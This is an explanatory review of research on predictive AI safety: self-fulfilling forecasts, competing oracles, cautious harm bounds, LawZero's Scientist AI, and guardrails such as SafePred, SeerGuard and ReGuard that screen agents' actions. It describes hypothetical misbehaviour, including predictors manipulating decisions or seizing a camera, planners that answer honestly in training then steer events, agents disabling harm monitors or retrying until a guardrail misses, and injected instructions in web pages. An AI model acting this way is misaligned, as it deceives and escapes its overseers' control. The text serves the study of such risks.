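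Developers usually train predictors on records of past events, which a new forecast can't change. They may later retrain on newer records, some of which earlier forecasts have influenced. Suppose each version of the newspaper's AI forecasts the frequency of runs that the previous version's forecast produced. If the first forecast is 50%, the next is 47.6%, and the forecasts eventually settle at 10%. If the first forecast is 70%, they settle at 90%.

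Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles down in this way if the measure of error is well behaved and the data do not respond too strongly to the model. The resulting model is the best one for the data it produces. In the bank example, retraining leads to an honest forecast and never pushes the AI towards 97%. But the first version's forecast still determines whether the bank is likely to survive, and nobody chose that forecast for its effect on the bank.

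Some researchers think that a strong enough predictor would try to bring about certain outcomes even if it was trained only on old records. To forecast well in unfamiliar areas, it has to choose which inputs to examine and which calculations to run, and training shapes these choices to make its forecasts more accurate. If the predictor later becomes able to influence events, using that ability would also make its forecasts more accurate. At the extreme, a model that predicts a camera's readings would do best by taking control of the camera and feeding it a blank image forever.

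Critics reply that this argument starts by assuming that the predictor is a planner. Training on old records compares each forecast with an event that has already happened. A half-formed tendency to distort forecasts in order to influence the world would only make them less accurate, so training would weaken it. Defenders answer that a capable planner could get a perfect training score by forecasting honestly, then start steering events once people relied on it. The critics point out that a predictor that crashed on its first day of use could also have a perfect training score, and that a planner would have to recognise training reliably before it had learned to do so.

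The critics show that training on old records doesn't reward steering, but they don't show that it prevents steering. In a forum post on oracles, Rubi and Johannes note that these records include no cases where the oracle's own forecast affected the result. An oracle that ignores its effects, which they call *consequence-blind*, can therefore fit the records as well as one that exploits them. They consider an oracle that ignores all its effects ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that would make it more likely.

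Another approach is to train *counterfactual oracles*, which forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. Developers would hide a random share of forecasts until the events had happened, and train only on those. This is less reliable if operators rephrase a question and ask it again, because the second answer can influence the event while the first stays hidden. The method can also fail when there are two oracles. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices, each forecast leaves out its own influence but has to account for the other's. The two forecasts can then be consistent only if they are self-fulfilling.

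### Forecasting each action separately

A forecast mostly affects events through what people do in response, so another remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) shows that this creates a new opportunity for manipulation. In the paper's example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast can match the actual risk, because a forecast above 70% brings extra care and cuts the risk to 20%, while any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the closest to 90% that still leaves the patient without extra care.

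Now suppose the hospital asks for both risks. If the predictor reports its true estimates, 90% with ordinary care and 20% with extra care, the hospital provides the extra care and the expected logarithmic score is −0.50. If the predictor instead reports that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds it. The 90% forecast for ordinary care is then correct and has a higher expected score, −0.33. The hospital doesn't discover that the other forecast was false, because it never tries the extra care. An overseer who compares an agent's plans by their predicted effects faces the same problem.

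An impossibility result from 2010 shows that this is a general problem. With a single predictor and a scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike, a decision maker can't be sure of always choosing the action they would prefer if they knew the truth. Hudson avoids this by making at least two predictors compete. Each receives

own score − average score of the others

If a more predictable action raises every predictor's score, the increases cancel, so no predictor gains by influencing the choice. Suppose one predictor forecasts a 95% risk of death with extra care and the other honestly forecasts 20%. Hudson's simplest rule judges each action by its most favourable forecast, so the hospital provides the care. The honest predictor then expects to score 1.9 and the other −1.9. Hudson proves that this kind of competition leads to the preferred action in every equilibrium, and that no other symmetric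 scoring rule provides the same incentive for honesty. The proofs assume that all predictors know the true probabilities.

Hudson tested the method with small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The ordinary training runs deliberately rewarded the network for influencing the choice. Its forecasts became more accurate for the chosen action but much less accurate across all actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Competition prevented this. In another test, Hudson took networks that had learned to manipulate the choice and stopped rewarding them for doing so, which is similar to training on past data. That alone reduced the manipulation, but competition between two differing forecasts reduced it faster and further. This gives some support to the critics' reply, but the networks were far too simple to behave well in training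 and then behave differently once people relied on them.

### A bound on harm when several theories fit

A predictor with no stake in the outcome can still be wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper limit on the risk of an action when several theories of the world fit the data. The paper imagines a committee of equally wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which one. If that person is in a minority that forecasts more risk than the others, the committee's average forecast is too low. The highest forecast is always at least as high as the correct one.

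Real theories are not equally plausible, so the method weighs them by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

Suppose the disk agent has searched for a second copy of the backup folder, the search tool has reported one, and the agent proposes to delete the folder. Three theories about the tool fit its past behaviour:

| Theory | Weight after the data | Risk of losing data |
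|---|---|---|
| The tool works as documented | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| It often mistakes old copies for current ones | 0.09 | 5% |
| It usually counts the folder itself as a second copy | 0.01 | 60% |

The average risk is 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.0114, or 1.14%. If the third theory is true, the risk is 60%, more than fifty times the average.

The cautious bound is the highest risk among the theories that remain plausible. We rank the theories by weight and choose a number α between 0 and 1. A theory remains plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. The second theory's weight is 0.09/0.99, or 9.1%, of that combined weight, and the third's is 1%. With α at 5%, only the first two theories remain and the bound is 5%. With α at 1% or less, all three remain and the bound is 60%.

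Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × P(true theory before any data)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is at least as high as the true risk at every step. Suppose the three theories started with equal weights of one third. A 95% guarantee requires α to be below 1.67%, which still allows the overseer to drop the third theory and use the 5% bound. A 99% guarantee requires α to be below 0.33%, so the third theory stays and the bound is 60%.

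If the company's limit is 2%, it would allow the deletion based on the average and block it based on either cautious bound. Under the most probable theory, the risk of that deletion is only 0.1%, so in most cases the company would be blocking a safe action.

A simpler rule applies when the data are independent samples from a fixed process. The overseer multiplies each theory's weight by its risk and uses the theory with the largest product, which here is the third (0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006). With enough data, the chosen theory's risk will be at least as high as the true risk. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. An agent's observations are also rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next.

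Both results require the true theory to be among those considered and to start with a weight above zero. If the search tool fails in some fourth way, no choice of α will fix that. The method also needs a definition of harm and accurate weights, which a real system could only approximate.

The cautious rule has an advantage over averaging when an agent might tamper with the records of harm. One theory may predict whether harm will occur, while another predicts only whether a monitor will record it. Their predictions match as long as the monitor works, so the data cannot show which theory is correct, and an average could give most of the weight to the wrong one. With a small enough α, the overseer is very likely to keep both theories and can block the first attempt to disable the monitor, provided that the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

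Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the bounds in a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the game. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and reward was low. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment confirms that caution reduces reward, but it doesn't show that the cautious bound balances safety and reward better than averaging does. Even a guardrail that knew the true risks often failed to prevent an explosion when it allowed a 10% risk per action, since 25 such actions in a row would have a 93% chance of causing one.

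### LawZero's Scientist AI

The bound assumes a source of honest probabilities. Today's language models first learn to imitate people, who write to persuade or to get what they want, and then learn to produce answers that raters approve of. Yoshua Bengio's laboratory LawZero argues that both stages can give a model goals nobody intended. Its alternative, the *Scientist AI*, is meant to understand the world without preferring any outcome. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances* (the range of actions available to a system). It proposes a system with a great deal of intelligence and as little goal-directedness and as few affordances as possible.

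The design starts with the training data, where a process called *contextualization* marks every record either as a fact or as something that somebody said. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. If an administrator wrote in March that a backup folder was redundant, the record would say that the administrator wrote this in March, and whether the folder was redundant would be a separate, unobserved question. Records of people saying that the Earth is flat would similarly teach the system about those people without teaching it that the Earth is flat. Bengio and colleagues, whose 2026 paper sets out the safety case, specify what contextualization must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm.

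The *Predictor*, a neural network, then learns to estimate the Bayesian probability that a statement is true in a given context, based on a broad prior over causal models and the fixed set of records. A second component, the *Explainer*, proposes unobserved statements that might account for the evidence. If somebody has claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. The Predictor assigns the probabilities and can average over several sets of explanations to produce its estimate.

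In the disk example, the Explainer might generate the explanation that the search tool counts the folder itself as a copy, and the Predictor would estimate how likely that is. Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the Explainer to be neutral, because it can't assign the probabilities. Combining the three theories' predictions by weight would give the 1.14% average. The guardrail in the 2026 design compares such averaged probabilities, so it lacks the protection that the 2024 bound gives when the true theory has little weight, unless designers add a safety margin.

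### Training without feedback from consequences

*Consequence invariance* means that no training signal depends on what a prediction causes in the world. Developers may train the Predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers, but they must not reward it because an answer led to a good result, or choose between versions by how well their forecasts turned out in use. They can add later events to the records for a future training run, but not for the current one. This resembles MONA's rule that approval must not depend on what happened after an action, but applies to a predictor instead of an agent.

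Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. Let σ be a relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, and let σQ be the predictor Q after that relabelling. Training is consequence-invariant if

P(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = P(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

Training must be as likely to produce the relabelled update as the original one, so it can't favour one of two futures that are equivalent under the prior.

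Bengio and colleagues give the example of a point that moves one step left or right at a time. The Predictor forecasts each step, and any forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling, so the Predictor could steer the point. A consequence-invariant predictor must behave symmetrically around zero. If it pushes the point right at position 3, it must push equally hard left at −3. It therefore can't drive the point towards +5 from both sides, but it could still drive it towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, and most real harms have no obvious mirror image. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how many symmetries exist, and they leave open exactly how the mathematical definition relates to the informal rule against feedback.

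Self-fulfilling forecasts need separate treatment. The Predictor learns to answer questions about what would happen if the system released a particular forecast. Ordinary code around it, called the *scaffold*, then looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = Q(event | do(release q))

In the bank example, 10%, 60% and 90% all satisfy this. The scaffold has to choose one by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the least predicted harm, which would select 10%. Someone still decides which future the forecast brings about, but the decision is in readable code instead of the network's weights.

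If no forecast is consistent, as in the hospital example, Bengio and colleagues suggest releasing one that comes close. The scaffold would release 70% by that rule alone, which leaves the patient without extra care. The hospital would do better to ask for the risk both with and without extra care, since a predictor with no stake in the outcome has no reason to misreport the effect of that care. But Fornasiere and colleagues say getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

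These hypothetical questions partly address Rubi and Johannes's concern that past records contain no cases of an oracle influencing events. Developers could create small, artificial cases in which a forecast changes the outcome and add the results to the records. The Predictor would then learn that its answers have effects without being rewarded for exploiting them. Only experiments can show whether it would generalise by treating larger effects the same way.

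### A safety bound with two factors

The central theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would break their limit on the added risk of harm from a whole deployment. They prove that at every stage of training

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Untrained predictors, whose weights are random, are sorted into narrow bands by how far their answers are from the ideal Bayesian ones. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R_shell is one in a trillion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C_bad is a trillion, the bound is 100%, which is useless.

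The proof takes a few lines. The dangerous share in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over any mix of bands that training visits has the same bound. Most of the difficulty is in showing that C_bad and R_shell are both small, and nobody can compute either directly.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The bound holds if C_bad is finite | Proved |
| The ideal Bayesian answer is consequence-invariant | Proved |
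| R_shell is small | Argued from how many errors a harmful plan needs |
| C_bad is small | Argued from consequence invariance |
| Enough training brings the Predictor close to the ideal answer | Assumed |
| Factual statements mean what people take them to mean | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| With ideal answers, the guardrail keeps the total risk acceptable | Assumed |

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor checking a mental-health chatbot's replies. Severely harming 100 users, through 100 critical replies each, would require the Predictor to underestimate the danger 10,000 times. If 1% of predictors made each error, independently of the others, the share that made them all would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

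Bengio and colleagues present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. Correlated errors could change the result completely. If one faulty habit, such as treating flattery as harmless, caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be close to 1%. They expect broad errors like this to put a predictor further from the ideal answers, in a different band, but that band still counts because R_shell is the largest share in any band. In their appendix, they acknowledge that dangerous predictors may not be rare if harmful errors coincide with common ways of being wrong.

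C_bad depends on what training selects for. Reinforcement learning towards some outcome could enormously multiply the share of predictors that bring it about, since it rewards them for doing so. Consequence-invariant training doesn't reward predictors for bringing about outcomes, so it would favour a dangerous predictor only by accident, for example if the predictor's errors happened to accompany something else that training favours. This is a good reason to expect a much smaller C_bad, but not enough to estimate its value.

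Researchers could refute the argument by finding many dangerous predictors within one narrow band, but a failed search would not confirm it, because a search can cover only a tiny part of such a large space. Anyone who doubts that C_bad is small can still rely on the weaker result that a fully trained Predictor matches the ideal answers and is therefore as safe as they are. This result doesn't cover the imperfect predictors that real training produces.

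Bengio and colleagues also specify that developers should not start from an existing language model, even though doing so would make the Predictor much cheaper to build. A language model has already learned from text full of human goals, so dangerous predictors might be much more common among its variants than among random networks.

### Hidden planners and unreported beliefs

A planner might form inside the network by chance, give honest answers during training and then try to influence events. Hudson lists several ways a predictor could become manipulative without being rewarded for it, including an internal search for high-scoring answers and generalisation from historical data to situations where its answers affect the outcome. Consequence invariance doesn't directly rule out either of these. Bengio and colleagues reply that a planner of any origin has to produce a long series of coordinated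 errors to get past the guardrail, so the argument from rarity still applies. Their reply therefore depends on the two unmeasured numbers.

This approach partly addresses the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In the diamond example, the labellers' answers would be recorded as things people said. The Predictor could then give different probabilities to "a viewer says the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is in the vault". Training would no longer directly reward it for judging the second statement as a viewer would. The Explainer must also put the reasons for an answer into words, and training penalises probabilities that contradict one another.

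This improves on training a reporter to match human labels, but it works only if the Predictor learns the ordinary meaning of "the diamond is in the vault". Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because the same words must fit measurements, paraphrases and many independent claims. They accept that the network could still hold beliefs it cannot express in language, but say their safety argument does not require a full solution.

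Another objection is that a useful system has to run experiments, use tools and gather information, so agents would outcompete an AI that only predicts. Bengio and colleagues would leave these actions to the scaffold, or to an untrusted agent whose proposals the Predictor checks. Training the Predictor on the results of those actions would reintroduce the feedback that the design is meant to exclude.

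### What the safety case leaves out

The theorem covers only harm from hidden goals or coordinated errors in the Predictor. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, people who misuse accurate answers, or agents built on top of the Predictor. It also leaves out manipulated training data and interactions between predictors, such as the two oracles that forecast semiconductor prices.

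The first exclusion is large because the theorem measures danger by the ideal Bayesian answer, which can itself be wrong. If nothing in the records suggests that a nightly job reads from the backup folder, a Predictor that matches the ideal answer may still give a low probability that deleting the folder will break anything. The guardrail would then allow the deletion, and any resulting damage would not count as a failure under the theorem.

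LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety case, states most of these limits but also concludes that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That is plausible for hidden goals, since coordinated deception would require inaccurate answers. It is not true of the guardrail, because a stricter limit blocks more harmless actions, as happened in the 2024 experiment.

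The 2026 paper argues from theory and reports no experiments. It proposes tests of its assumptions, such as whether a predictor gives consistent answers when researchers paraphrase or translate a factual statement, and whether it distinguishes whether a claim is true from whether someone made it. Fornasiere and colleagues say the system is under construction and that LawZero is evaluating each component at increasing scale.

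## Checking an agent's actions before they are carried out

Simpler guardrails than LawZero's already screen agents' actions in experiments, mostly using ordinary language models to make the predictions. They share a basic loop:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A world model predicts what the action would change.
3. A scorer rates the risk of the predicted result, often against a written list of rules.
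4. The guardrail lets the action run, blocks it, replaces it, sends it back to the agent for revision or refers it to a person.

Reactive guardrails leave out the second step. *OSGuard* (2026) describes one that reads the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, then labels the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. This can stop a click on a phishing link. But if the disk agent proposed deleting an old backup folder, nothing on the screen would show that a nightly job reads from it. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent setting up a programming project changes the computer's main version of Python. This fixes the immediate problem but breaks other software that needs the old version, and the repair may require reinstalling the system.

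*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses risk that accumulates over several routine steps. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and later create a public link to it. The guardrail keeps a compact summary of everything the agent has done, predicts how the next action would change that summary, and computes two risk scores. It blocks an action that looks dangerous in itself. It holds an action when weaker signs of danger have accumulated, which is a natural point to consult a person.

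### Can any later choice still avoid failure?

A guardrail that predicts consequences has to look far enough ahead. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, take their answer from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping machines within safe limits. They start with a failure margin ℓ(s), which measures how far state s is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. The *safety value* of a state is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it does everything it can to stay safe:

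V(s) = max over policies of [min over time of ℓ(sₜ)]

If V is negative, failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. In a predictable environment, where action a leads from s to s′, the value follows a recursive rule:

Q(s, a) = min{ℓ(s′), V(s′)}

V(s) = max over actions of Q(s, a)

The guardrail allows an action if Q is positive. Otherwise it substitutes the action with the highest Q.

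Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stalled truck around a bend. A traffic report gives the truck's position, but the car's camera will show the truck only from 30 metres away. Each second, the car either keeps its speed or brakes, slowing by 5 metres per second. Stopping takes four seconds and 17.5 + 12.5 + 7.5 + 2.5 = 40 metres. If the margin is the distance to the truck, the safety value at 20 metres per second is that distance minus 40.

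| Distance to truck | Distance after another second at full speed | Q of not braking | Filter that looks one second ahead | Safety-value filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 m | 55 m | 15 | Allow | Allow |
| 55 m | 35 m | −5 | Allow | Brake |
| 35 m | 15 m | −25 | Allow | Already braking |
| 15 m | Collision | −45 | Brake, too late | Already braking |

The safety-value filter brakes 55 metres from the truck, well before the truck comes into view, and the car stops 15 metres short of it. The one-second filter first intervenes at 15 metres, when the car will hit the truck at almost 16 metres per second even with full braking. A filter that checked only the camera image would intervene at the same point.

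### A monitor with a fallback policy

In most environments, nobody can calculate these values exactly. Pandya and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate Q from a written description of the situation. They trained it in a simulator that reported actual failures, such as collisions. The resulting guardrail, ReGuard, uses the same estimates to detect dangerous actions and to choose safer ones. It can guard different agents without access to their weights.

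Standard learning methods may not converge on the recursive rule, so Pandya and colleagues use a discounted version:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s′) + γ min{ℓ(s′), V(s′)}

Discounting gives extra weight to safety margins in the near future, which can hide a later danger. For the car at 55 metres, when γ is 0.99, the Q for not braking is −4.3, so the filter brakes. But when γ is 0.9, Q is +2.0, so the filter lets the car pass the point of no return.

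In the first test, a simulated car had to steer between obstacles. When the guardrail did all the steering, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a version that had access to the exact state of the simulator and 39.5% for the best of five larger language models prompted to act as a safety filter. ReGuard's monitor detected only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback policy would fail to recover. Heavy discounting may be one cause of these misses.

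The researchers then let other language models drive and used the guardrails only to intervene. A monitor trained to predict collisions one step ahead had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation when it predicted a collision. It did not increase the number of cars that reached the goal. Adding a fallback policy, which reached the goal in 81.9% of runs on its own, barely helped because the monitor triggered it too late to recover. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three driving models.

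In the second test, an agent had to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. One cart held seven items worth $469.89. An unguarded Llama agent removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. It could still remove two of the four remaining items, but the two cheapest cost $50.99 together, so it could no longer succeed. Each removal had lowered the total, so a filter that checked only for progress would have approved all three. ReGuard finished at $40.94. It succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with four or five for the unguarded Llama models. But GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without any special training.

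In the third test, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver, played by another language model. Its interventions raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who followed only advice that sounded urgent, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct direction to steer, so the test measured its ability to persuade the driver more than its ability to predict consequences.

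The method needs a simulator that reliably reports failures, and many settings where agents work have none. The training also fixes the definition of failure, so a company with different requirements would have to train another guardrail.

### SafePred on the desktop

SafePred, by Chen and colleagues, guards agents that operate a desktop computer. It uses a language model as the world model, so it doesn't need a simulator. The model reads the task, the plan, the current screen, recent steps and the proposed action. It then describes in words what will change on the screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task, including whether it will do anything irreversible. Chen and colleagues chose this over predicting each later screen in turn because they consider long rollouts unreliable in changing or hostile environments. The model also lists any safety rules the predicted result would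 break. If the risk is too high, the agent gets an explanation and revises its action and plan.

SafePred was tested with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. On OS-Harm, which covers both attacks and an agent's own mistakes, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent complied with the safety rules from 87% to 99%, and the share completed from 22% to 35%. On WASP, which plants malicious instructions in web pages, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and completion from 63.1% to 97.6%. Completion may have risen partly because SafePred's rules require each action to serve the user's goal, so the guardrail also helps the agent do the task. On OS-Harm, SafePred nearly doubled the number of tokens processed per task and tripled the average running time.

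Chen and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 1,400 examples of larger models' predictions. With this model as the guardrail, compliance on OS-Harm was 94% and completion was 23%. The training examples also came from OS-Harm, so the model might do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

These results are weaker evidence for long-range foresight than they appear. The unguarded agent broke the rules in only three of the 44 OS-Harm tasks that Chen and colleagues classed as having delayed risks. SafePred prevented all three violations. A generic safety prompt did too, although the agent completed only one task with it. SafePred labelled individual steps on WASP as safe or unsafe with 90.6% accuracy, compared with 89.5% for the best reactive guardrail. Lin and colleagues later tested SafePred on four other benchmarks and found that it flagged only 15% to 38% of unsafe runs. However,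 SafePred was a competitor to their own system, and the tasks were quite different from desktop work.

### SeerGuard on the phone

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate a phone. It screens the user's instruction, then each action the agent proposes. The second check matters more. The researchers found that the user's instruction was itself dangerous in only 14 of the 150 high-risk tasks in MobileSafetyBench. In the other 136, the danger appeared during the task. For example, a user might ask the agent to read a post that turns out to contain an instruction to buy shares.

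Before each action, SeerGuard's model writes a short prediction of what the next screen will show, labels the action safe or unsafe, and gives a reason. If the label is unsafe, the agent stops. Yu and colleagues made the model by training Qwen3-VL-8B on 148,000 examples. These included 59,000 general safety texts, 33,000 examples from phone screens, 8,000 synthetic descriptions of risky and safe phone actions, and 48,000 yes-or-no questions about what the next screen would show. Other AI models wrote many of the labels.

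Yu and colleagues report combined scores. Their risk-cost score is

α × (share of high-risk tasks completed) + (1 − α) × (share of low-risk tasks refused)

Each score is reported for several values of α, so readers can calculate the two shares it combines. GPT-5.1 without SeerGuard scored 0.301 at α = 0.8 and 0.192 at α = 0.5, which means it completed 37% of high-risk tasks and refused 1% of low-risk ones. The same calculation with the other score gives the share of low-risk tasks completed.

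| Agent | High-risk tasks completed, without and with SeerGuard | Low-risk tasks completed, without and with SeerGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43%, 13% | 42%, 34% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37%, 13% | 92%, 65% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 46%, 16% | 93%, 69% |

SeerGuard prevents about two-thirds of the dangerous completions. The two stronger agents completed about a quarter fewer low-risk tasks with it, although Yu and colleagues describe the loss of usability as minimal.

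The model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83.2% for people. However, predicting screens accurately was not enough for a model to recognise danger. Other researchers had trained a version of Qwen3-VL to predict screens without safety examples, and it was worse at identifying unsafe runs than the original Qwen3-VL.

### Does the forecast itself make the agent safer?

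A guardrail gives the agent a forecast, but it also interrupts the agent and makes it reconsider. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects. They tested four agents with no forecasts, with forecasts available on request, and with a guardrail that used forecasts to block actions.

In digital workflows, the blocking guardrail raised all four agents' safety scores by 3 to 10 points out of 100. One agent's task-completion score fell by 8 points and another's by 5, while the other two changed little. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33% for one agent and fell for the other three. The guardrail multiplied token use by 6.3 in the workflows and by 3.2 in the household tasks.

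The researchers then replaced the forecasts for one agent with irrelevant text. Its safety score was 3.5 points higher than with real forecasts, and its completion score was 10.5 points lower. When they inverted the forecasts, safety reached 90.1 but completion fell to 13.7. An agent that does very little breaks few rules, so a gain in safety alone doesn't show that the forecasts were good.

DreamGuard provides some evidence that accurate predictions help. When Lin and colleagues removed its prediction of the next state, it wrongly interrupted 25.4% of safe runs on one benchmark, up from 9.8%, and caught about the same share of unsafe runs.

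### Agents that can ask for a forecast

Another design lets the agent decide when to call a world model as a tool to predict what an action would do. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models this option in four kinds of task: crossing an icy grid with holes, navigating rooms, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving box-pushing puzzles. The world model was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate.

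| Model | Tasks in which it called the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | over 99% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

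Six of the nine models did worse when they had access to an accurate simulator. GPT-5 improved clearly in two settings where a wrong move can be hard to undo, from 77% to 89% on the ice task and from 6% to 14% on the puzzles. It did slightly worse at finding its way through rooms.

Qian and colleagues conclude that larger models were more reluctant to use the simulator. This holds for both pairs of GPT models, but the smallest Qwen model hardly used it, and Llama-4-Maverick, the larger of the two Llama models, used it almost every time. Forcing agents to simulate before acting made their results worse still. Runs with more simulator calls also tended to fail more often, perhaps partly because agents used it more on harder tasks.

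The researchers found that agents often reacted to a simulation by planning again and again without making progress. In separate tests on questions about images, models tended to use simulation to confirm an answer they had already chosen. Qian and colleagues suggest having an agent simulate several alternatives and compare the results.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones behaved similarly when Zhao and colleagues made forecasts optional. Agents requested a forecast in 25% to 47% of workflow runs, and GPT-5.6-Terra never requested one in the household tasks. A safety check that runs only when the agent asks for it would therefore miss many actions. In the workflows, agents usually changed their action after seeing a forecast, but the new action was safer in at most a fifth of the cases assessed.

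### From prediction error to harm

A survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Towards Safe World Models*, traces how a fault in a world model can lead to harm:

fault → wrong internal state → wrong prediction → wrong estimate of risk → wrong ranking of plans → wrong action → harm → misleading records

In one example, a robot approaches an obstacle it cannot see. Its memory loses the obstacle's position, so its world model predicts a clear path, and its planner chooses that path. A delay in carrying out commands then leaves too little time to stop. Some faults don't involve all of these stages, as when a planner ignores a correct warning.

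Wang and colleagues call an error *decision-critical* if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as whether a plan is acceptable. Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with more than a 2% risk of data loss. Estimating a 2.1% risk as 1.9% would let the action through, but the guardrail would still block an action whose 60% risk was estimated as 30%.

**Missing or outdated information.** A prediction can be correct for a situation that no longer exists. The disk agent might find a second copy of a folder at 2:00, and a colleague might delete that copy at 2:10. If the agent deletes the folder at 2:15, the data is lost, even though the agent's world model was correct about what deletion does. Repeating the search immediately before the deletion would leave less time for such a change.

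**Underestimated risks and repeated attempts.** Planning tends to select actions whose risks the model underestimates, and a guardrail that sends actions back for revision gives the agent more chances to find such an action. If the guardrail has an independent 5% chance of missing each harmful proposal, an agent that makes ten harmful proposals has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. SafePred limits the number of attempts.

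False alarms add up over a long task. SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe actions in its developers' test. At that rate, a task with 20 safe actions would have a 60% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. DreamGuard's developers addressed this by basing its alarm threshold on whole runs. They recorded the highest risk score in each of a set of safe runs, then chose a threshold that only a small share of those scores exceeded. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5%, the threshold would be the 95th score in ascending order. The method works only if new runs resemble those used to set the threshold. DreamGuard interrupted 3.7% of safe runs on the benchmark that supplied its calibration data, but between 9.8% and 29.4% on three others.

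False alarms matter more when unsafe runs are rare. On a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe phone tasks, SeerGuard's model caught 79% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 40% of the safe ones. At those rates, if one run in 100 were unsafe, 10,000 runs would produce 79 correct alarms and about 4,000 false ones. A person reviewing every alarm might soon start approving the flagged runs without looking.

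**Delay.** SeerGuard takes about 1.7 seconds to check an action, and SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds in Lin and colleagues' tests. A phone screen usually won't change in that time. The car in the earlier example would travel 34 metres during a 1.7-second check, so if the check began at 55 metres, the answer would arrive too late for the car to stop. DreamGuard averages 25 milliseconds, in which the car would travel half a metre, but it cannot propose a safer action, so another system would have to brake. A fallback policy can also fail if the guardrail switches to it in a state from which the policy cannot recover.

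**Misleading records.** Suppose the disk agent proposes a deletion without checking for a second copy, and the guardrail makes it check first. If the log pairs the proposal with the good result, a world model trained on that log will learn that unchecked deletions are safe. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the action an agent proposes from the one it carries out. Accurate logs prevent this mistake, but they still can't show what a blocked action would have done.

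## Measuring how well a world model predicts

Planners and guardrails rely on a world model's forecasts, so researchers also test the model separately by comparing its predictions with what the environment does. A poor model can get a nearly perfect score if the test is easy.

### One step ahead

In the simplest test, the model predicts the next state from a recorded state and action. AgentWorldBench, the test set in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, does this for software agents. Its developers recorded five leading AI models working on nine existing benchmarks, in settings that include terminals, web pages and phones. A judge model scores each prediction against the environment's real response on five criteria.

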